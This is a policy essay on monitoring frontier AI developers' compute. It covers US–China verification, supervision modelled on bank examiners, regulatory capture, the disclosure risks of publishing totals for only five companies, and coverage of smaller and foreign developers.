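Even good meters would cover only the sites that a country had declared. To find the others, the institute wants US intelligence agencies to combine satellite and infrared images, intercepted communications, human sources and records of chip sales. Intelligence has helped check nuclear treaties in a similar way. Current estimates are far too imprecise for a national balance check. ChinaTalk's and the institute's counts of the compute available to China differ by about 1.9 million H100-equivalents, or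 19 times the cluster in the worked example. Some of China's capacity is also in rented data centres abroad, so an agreement between Washington and Beijing would need help from the countries that host them.

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI, but neither has announced any agreement on checks. Companies from both countries signed voluntary safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, while according to China's account AI should stay "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans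 must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported that no written statement from the talks included this. None of these accounts mentions limits on training, exchanges of compute figures or inspections.

The institute recommends using the dialogue to discuss which verification tools each side would accept, and whether the two countries or a third party should operate them. China may distrust a meter that the US government helped to design, and the institute admits that American involvement could reduce foreign confidence. It still favors starting without waiting for other governments to join, because it thinks speed matters more. China would then need to be able to examine and test the equipment before it had reason to accept the readings.

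## How concentration among a few developers changes monitoring

Only about five companies in the United States build frontier models at the largest scale. A tax office watches millions of taxpayers, so it can use samples and averages to find unusual cases. A regulator watching five companies can hardly use averages, but it can know each company far better. It may also come to depend on the companies it is supposed to check.

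### Concentration at each layer

A few companies dominate every stage of the industry, though developers have a smaller share of the market than their suppliers do:

| Layer | Companies | Their share |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | The vast majority of AI compute |
| Chip manufacture | TSMC | The large majority of the most advanced chips |
| Ownership | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | 71% of AI compute in late 2025 |
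| Frontier development | OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, SpaceXAI | Less than half of working AI compute in late 2025 |

Epoch AI estimates that the hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute rose from 63% in early 2024 to 71% in late 2025. The data don't cover every owner, so the true share may be somewhat lower. Nvidia's data-centre revenue is also concentrated, with four or five customers providing about half of it between 2024 and 2026, according to Epoch AI.

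OpenAI, the largest user among the frontier developers, had only 10% to 15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15% to 20%. Their share could grow quickly. In an illustration from Epoch AI, two leading developers start with 20% between them and grow a third faster than the industry, which doubles their share in two and a half years and brings it to about 80% within five. Nobody knows whether spending on chips can keep growing fast enough for this to happen.

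### Investors, landlords and competitors

Several companies have more than one kind of relationship with the same developer:

| Company | Rents computing capacity to | Owns shares in | Competes through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
| Amazon | Anthropic, OpenAI | Anthropic | Its own models, on an unclear scale |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | OpenAI, Anthropic | Its own models, on an unclear scale |
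| SpaceX | Anthropic, Google | – | SpaceXAI |

When Anthropic grows, Google gains as its cloud provider and shareholder but loses as its competitor. Google's billing records are still good evidence of how much capacity Anthropic rents, but a regulator can't assume Google is impartial. Google might describe an ambiguous computing job in a way that protects a valuable customer, or in a way that draws officials' attention to a rival. Asking every cloud company for the same raw records would reduce both risks.

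These relationships also spread the effects of enforcement. If SpaceXAI filed a false report and a regulator ordered SpaceX to shut down its Memphis data centres, Anthropic and Google would lose capacity too, although they had done nothing wrong. An official who wanted to avoid that might ignore the false report.

### A full count and tailored questions

The clearest benefit of concentration is that a regulator can survey every large developer instead of a sample. Statistical offices often do the same with the largest firms in business surveys. A full count has no sampling error, so the remaining errors come from unclear definitions, reporting mistakes and dishonesty.

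Epoch AI's widest intervals are for Google DeepMind and Meta, whose parent companies presumably know how they divide their chips. If both parents reported that split, much of the uncertainty about the five developers' total would be removed.

A regulator can also ask each company different questions. It could ask Google how it divides chips between DeepMind, cloud customers and advertising, and SpaceX which buildings its tenants occupy. It could ask OpenAI whether its figures include the servers Microsoft uses to sell OpenAI's models. A standard form for thousands of companies would have to leave out most of these questions.

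The cloud market is also concentrated, so cloud companies can provide a second source of information. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has rented mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Google and Amazon. Requests to those five companies would therefore have covered most of the compute the two developers rented in 2025, though both have since added suppliers.

### Supervisors assigned to one company

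With so few companies, a government can also assign officials to each one permanently. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses bank supervision as its main model. In 2014 the Federal Reserve had teams of 15 to 20 people for each of the eight largest US bank holding companies. Supervising five AI developers with teams of that size would take 75 to 100 people.

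Such supervisors could request almost any document, attend internal meetings and question staff. Over several years, they would also learn how one company works. They would not necessarily need to be based in its offices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps inspectors at power plants, where the dangers are physical, but British bank regulators tend not to station staff inside banks.

In *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, Wills suggests a law that would forbid developers from certain activities, such as training a model above a compute threshold, unless they accepted supervision. Supervisors could start with informal guidance, and delay a release or revoke a licence only if they found a serious risk. Wills argues that this would let a government learn about the industry before it wrote rigid rules. Supervisors could also find out about models that a developer uses internally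 but has never announced.

Banking also shows why a regulator might need supervisors as well as reports. Tarullo (2026) explains in *Is Bank Supervision Fit for Purpose?* that nobody can directly measure a bank's risk of failure, so regulators set limits on substitutes, such as how much capital a bank has. Banks then look for ways around these limits. After regulators imposed charges on credit banks had promised customers, some banks reportedly offered credit lines that were "uncommitted" on paper but came with informal assurances. Banks don't formally report these lines, so regulators need someone inside the bank to notice them.

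Training compute is also a proxy for danger. A supervisor who knew a developer well might notice things that a quarterly form would probably not reveal, such as managers relabeling a capabilities project as safety research or splitting a training run to keep each part under a threshold.

### What bank supervision has achieved

The best evidence for close supervision comes from *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2020). It uses data on how supervisors spent their time to show that the largest banks in each supervisory district got extra attention, even after accounting for their size, complexity and risk. Compared with similar banks elsewhere, these banks had less risky loans and less volatile results, and suffered less when the industry was in trouble. They did not grow more slowly or earn less.

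Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, is the best-known evidence against it. The bank had quadrupled in size within a few years and had no chief risk officer for most of its last year. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, compared with about 45% across the industry, so its customers had good reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. Tarullo finds that supervisors underestimated these risks and failed to follow through on problems they had identified. The bank's reported capital stayed well above the legal minimum throughout because the rules allowed it to leave out losses on bonds it planned to keep.

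Silicon Valley Bank's failure is not a direct test of the model proposed for AI, because it was only the 16th-largest US bank and not one of the eight that regulators supervise most intensively. But Tarullo thinks a few of the largest banks might also have failed in the 2007–2009 crisis if the government had not rescued them.

Tarullo expects such failures to recur, even under officials who believe in supervision. Bank supervision is confidential and depends on judgement, so senior officials struggle to see whether their own examiners are doing it well. They respond with standard procedures, which make examiners less willing to use the judgement that justified supervision. Political support for supervision also changes, and in October 2025 the Federal Reserve was planning to cut its supervision staff by 30%. Tarullo thinks AI tools may eventually be the best remedy. That would be awkward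 for an AI regulator if the tools came from a company it supervised.

Banks have widely accepted measures of risk, and nuclear engineers estimate how often a reactor's core is likely to be damaged. Nobody has an equivalent for frontier models, so AI supervisors would have more discretion than bank or nuclear supervisors and less basis for defending their decisions.

### Dependence on the companies

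Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator serves the interests of the industry it oversees at the public's expense. It can happen without bribery. GAO's *Large Bank Supervision* (2019), a report by the US Congress's audit office, lists several causes, including regulators relying on companies for information and staff moving between the two. Examiners may also come to share the outlook of people they meet every week.

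AI developers have the same advantages over their regulators that banks have, and probably a larger lead in expertise. Most people who know how to train a frontier model work for the companies that do it. Governments can hire some of them, but few governments can match the pay. An official who wants to return to industry has only a handful of potential employers, and antagonizing one of them could rule out a fifth of the available jobs.

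Bank regulators have tried to reduce the danger by changing where examiners work. In OCC (2014), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, promised to rotate its large-bank examiners every five years in cities with several large banks. It also promised to keep fewer examiners inside individual banks and to have 100 specialists comparing banks, up from 21. In 2017 the OCC reversed an initiative to move its examination teams off bank premises because it considered the move impractical.

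Rotating officials among AI developers would be harder. At five years per company, an official would need 25 years to cover five companies. Each move would also put someone who knows one developer's secrets in close contact with its competitor. Moving officials more often would make them less likely to grow too close to a company, but would also reduce the detailed knowledge that makes dedicated supervision worthwhile.

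Good records are a cheaper protection against capture. GAO found that OCC teams did not have to document the internal discussions behind important decisions and had to delete drafts of some key documents. The OCC assessed the risk of capture using only the tone of its press coverage and whether examiners rotated on time. It disagreed with five of GAO's nine recommendations. Still, the safeguards that GAO criticised had some value. When examiners left for jobs at banks, the OCC was supposed to check their recent work for bias. Of 86 departures for which staff had filled in a questionnaire between 2015 and 2017, GAO found three where it thought the OCC should have done a review but had not.

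Private verifiers would have a similar problem. Daniel King, of the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act's plan for licensed verifiers and expects competition to improve their work. But developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, and only a few companies are large enough to need one. If the market had four equally large clients, a verifier that lost one would lose up to a quarter of its possible business. King responds that the Commerce Department could revoke the licence of a verifier that did biased work. This helps only if the department can recognise biased work, which again requires in-house expertise.

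Companies are also helping to design their own oversight. A Lawfare article reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each published a framework for federal AI rules in June 2026. Google proposed a body like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices US stockbrokers under government supervision. Google DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, called for an industry-funded version in July. The companies understand the technology, so their proposals deserve attention, but a body that depends on them for money and expertise would need strong outside supervision.

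The government also buys AI and works with developers, which complicates its role as their regulator. In April 2026 the Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve privately briefed the heads of five large banks on Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding software flaws. Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* reports that Anthropic declined to release the model publicly and worked with the government to give a small group of vetted companies access for defensive use. Officials who rely on a developer's model to protect banks may hesitate to punish that developer for a late report. They could also misuse a reporting duty to pressure a supplier in a contract dispute.

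### Few comparisons and costly refusals

Supervisors could see that Silicon Valley Bank was unusual because they could compare it with many other banks. A regulator has few figures to compare with the 6% of research compute that Anthropic reported using for safety. Even with figures from all five developers, it would struggle to tell whether a low share meant neglect or only a difference in timing or definitions.

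The effect of a rule is also hard to measure when there are only a few developers. Hirtle and colleagues needed many similar banks to separate the effect of supervision from other influences. If safety spending rose at three of five developers after a new rule came into force, that alone would not show whether the rule was responsible. The regulator would have to study each company's records and ask the people who made the decisions.

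Each company's cooperation also matters much more. In a survey of 1,000 firms of equal size, one refusal removes 0.1% of the data. If OpenAI refused to report, the regulator would lose data on about 28% of the five developers' compute. A refusal by Google would remove the data on DeepMind's 26% and the records of the compute Google rents to Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The regulator could fill the gap with outside estimates, but Epoch AI's interval for OpenAI spans more than 900,000 H100-equivalents. A large developer therefore has more power to bargain over what it reports than a small firm in a large industry.

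### Totals that give away a company's figure

Companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust the regulator to keep their figures secret. Chan and colleagues suggested publishing only industry totals, but with five companies a total can give away more than it seems to. Epoch AI's medians for the end of 2025 can stand in for the confidential reports:

| Developer | H100-equivalents | Share of the total (%) |
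|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 26 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 16 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 10 |

Suppose the regulator publishes only the total, 6,127,000. DeepMind can subtract its own figure and learn that the other four developers have 4,544,000 between them. OpenAI can't have more than that, but this limit is 2.6 times OpenAI's real figure, so DeepMind has learned very little.

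DeepMind may already know something about Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, however. Together they have 2,801,000. If DeepMind can estimate each of them to within 5%, it knows their combined figure to within about 140,000. It can subtract that estimate too, and the result will be within 140,000 of OpenAI's true figure, an error of at most 8%. The result depends on how much DeepMind knows beforehand:

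| What DeepMind knows about the other three | Largest error in its estimate of OpenAI (%) |
|---|---|
| Each to within 20% | 32 |
| Each to within 10% | 16 |
| Each to within 5% | 8 |
| Anthropic's exact figure, and Meta and SpaceXAI to within 5% | 5 |

Public estimates are much less precise than this. Epoch AI's interval for Anthropic runs from 29% below its median to 44% above it. But DeepMind's parent company rents chips to Anthropic and Meta and rents other chips from SpaceX, so it probably knows more than the public.

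Statistical offices have dealt with this problem for decades, because a table of sales by industry and region may have only two or three firms behind some of its numbers. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of a European handbook on statistical confidentiality, describes the usual rules. In the formulas below, *X* is the total, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the largest and second-largest companies' figures. The settings are invented for the example:

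| Rule | Withhold the total if | Five developers | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum frequency | Fewer than 3 companies contribute | 5 companies | Publish |
| Dominance | The two largest have more than 85% | 54% | Publish |
| *p*% rule, with *p* = 10 | *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ is less than 10% of *x*₁ | 2,801,000 against 174,000 | Publish |
| (*p*, *q*) rule, with *p* = 10 and *q* = 5 | *X* − *x*₁ − *x*₂ is less than (*p* ÷ *q*) × *x*₁ | 2,801,000 against 3,486,000 | Withhold |

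The minimum is usually three because, if only two companies contribute, each can subtract its own figure from the total to find the other's. The *p*% rule protects the largest company from the second largest, which is in the best position to estimate its figure. The office sets *p* as the smallest percentage error it will allow in that estimate. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of a US government paper, explains that the *p*% rule assumes companies can guess one another's figures only to within 100% before the total is published. The (*p*, *q*) rule lets the office assume that they can guess more closely, to within *q*%.

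The total for the five developers fails only the (*p*, *q*) rule. With *p* at 10, the regulator should withhold the total if DeepMind could estimate the other three developers' figures to within about 6%. Otherwise, it could publish the total. The regulator has to judge what competitors know, because it can't measure this.

An office can announce which rule it uses to hide sensitive totals, but it should keep the rule's settings secret. Suppose everyone knows that the office prevents anyone from estimating a hidden total more closely than 20% either way. A reader who works out from the rest of the table that the total is between 80 and 120 can then guess that it is exactly 100.

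The figures that people tracking safety most want would be harder to protect than figures for total compute. Suppose five developers report how much compute their AI agents use for safety research. Two of them use 50,000 and 49,000 H100-equivalents, and the other three use 1,000 between them. A simple dominance rule would allow the total of 100,000 to be published, because no company accounts for more than 90% of it. But the second-largest developer could subtract its own 49,000 from the total and estimate the largest developer's use at 51,000, which is only 2% too high. The handbook uses the same numbers to show why offices should prefer the *p*% rule.

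Hiding a sensitive figure is not enough if readers can calculate it from the rest of the table. If the regulator published total research compute of 3 million, capabilities research of 2.75 million and alignment research of 150,000, anyone could work out that the one missing category was 100,000. The regulator would have to hide a second category as well, so that readers could work out only the sum of the two. In a table this small, hiding two figures could remove most of the useful information.

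Other disclosures can also undo the protection that aggregation provides. If four of five developers published their own capacity, for instance in securities filings, anyone could subtract those figures from the total to find the fifth's. A regulator that counted data centres instead of companies could wrongly judge a total safe to publish, since ten sites in one state might belong to only two owners.

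Publishing a less exact figure is often better than withholding it. If the regulator rounded the total to 6 million, readers would know only that it was between 5.5 million and 6.5 million. DeepMind's estimate of OpenAI's compute could then be wrong by about 37%, up from 8%, even if DeepMind could estimate the other three developers' compute to within 5%. The rounded total would still be accurate enough for most public purposes, such as showing whether the industry's compute had doubled. Statistical offices sometimes add small random errors to companies' figures to make such estimates less accurate.

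Besides the legal risk, the regulator could lose accurate data. The European handbook warns that a company that realises a competitor could work out its figure may refuse to answer the next survey, or answer falsely if the survey is compulsory.

### Whether monitoring protects the largest companies

Opponents of AI rules often argue that large companies can afford to comply and small ones cannot, so the rules protect the companies they were meant to control. Their favourite precedent is banking. Jonathan Gould, head of the OCC, told a House committee in 2026 that the Dodd-Frank Act, the main US banking law after the 2008 crisis, had created a "moat" around the largest banks, according to Starling Insights' *US OCC's Gould Testifies on Supervisory Reform Efforts* (2026). FindKnowDo's *OCC Touts Progress on New Bank Formation* reports that Gould blamed a "too-small-to-succeed" environment for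 halving the number of community banks with less than $1 billion in assets.

The precedent is weaker than it sounds. The number of US banks had been falling since the 1980s, long before the law, largely because banks merged. Gould was also arguing for changes at his own agency. Still, the mechanism is real, because some costs of reporting are about the same for every company. Suppose that complying with a monitoring system costs $20 million a year:

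| Yearly spending on AI development | Compliance as a share of spending (%) |
|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.2 |
| $334 million | 6 |
| $50 million | 40 |

The usual reply is to exempt small companies. King points out that the FRONTIER Act would put no duties on the vast majority of AI companies, because they don't train frontier models. That protects a company with $50 million, but it does less for one spending close to $334 million a year, the threshold for the bill's "large" tier, because a little more growth could greatly increase its costs. Phasing in the duties over a wider range of spending would help.

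Reporting requirements are unlikely to keep new companies away from the frontier, because no company that can raise money on OpenAI's scale would give up over a $20 million reporting system. Rules that require approval before release are a more serious concern. A delay of several months could ruin a new company, while an established one could rely on income from its existing products. Standards raise a similar concern, because if the largest developers' current practices became the definition of adequate safety, a newcomer with a different and better method might still have to copy them.

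Monitoring can also work against large companies. Records of who rents computing power to whom would help competition authorities see whether a cloud company was favouring its own AI laboratory over its tenants. On balance, the entrenchment argument is a good reason to limit licensing and to let small developers and independent researchers help write the standards, but a weak reason to oppose confidential reports from companies that spend billions.

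### Developers outside the top five

A monitoring system built for five companies would miss other language-model developers that are only a few months behind the leaders. A dedicated team at OpenAI would learn about a dangerous capability early, but it would not learn which smaller company was about to reproduce it.

Concentration among cloud companies partly makes up for this. A smaller developer that rents its chips often rents from a hyperscaler, so a regulator could ask the hyperscalers to report any new customer that rents enough chips for a large training run. This would not cover companies that own their chips or rent from small providers.

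Models with downloadable weights are harder to track. Epoch AI thinks demand for models such as DeepSeek's, which are not far behind the best, may be growing quickly. A regulator might get a report about the original training run, but after release thousands of organisations can run or retrain the model on their own hardware. No company has a complete record of that use, so officials would have to rely on surveys and estimates.

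Foreign developers are outside the system unless they do business in the country or rent its chips. American supervisors could not, for example, attend meetings at a laboratory in Hangzhou. A monitoring system that covered only US developers might therefore give a detailed account of the industry and still miss an important foreign model.

The system would also need to change if concentration fell. Dedicated teams for 20 developers would need 300 to 400 people. A government that takes the risk seriously could still staff them, since the OCC alone had about 720 examiners for its largest banks in 2018. Teams for 100 developers would need 1,500 to 2,000 people, many of them watching companies that posed little danger. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* suggests a tiered system in that case, with lighter checks for most developers.

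Some of the difficulties would ease if there were 20 developers of equal size. A company that knew the other 18 companies' figures to within 5% could use the total to estimate a competitor's figure only to within 90%, so the regulator could publish exact totals safely. One company's refusal to report would remove 5% of the data instead of 28%. Officials could also start to compare companies and notice unusual ones, though they would know much less about each.
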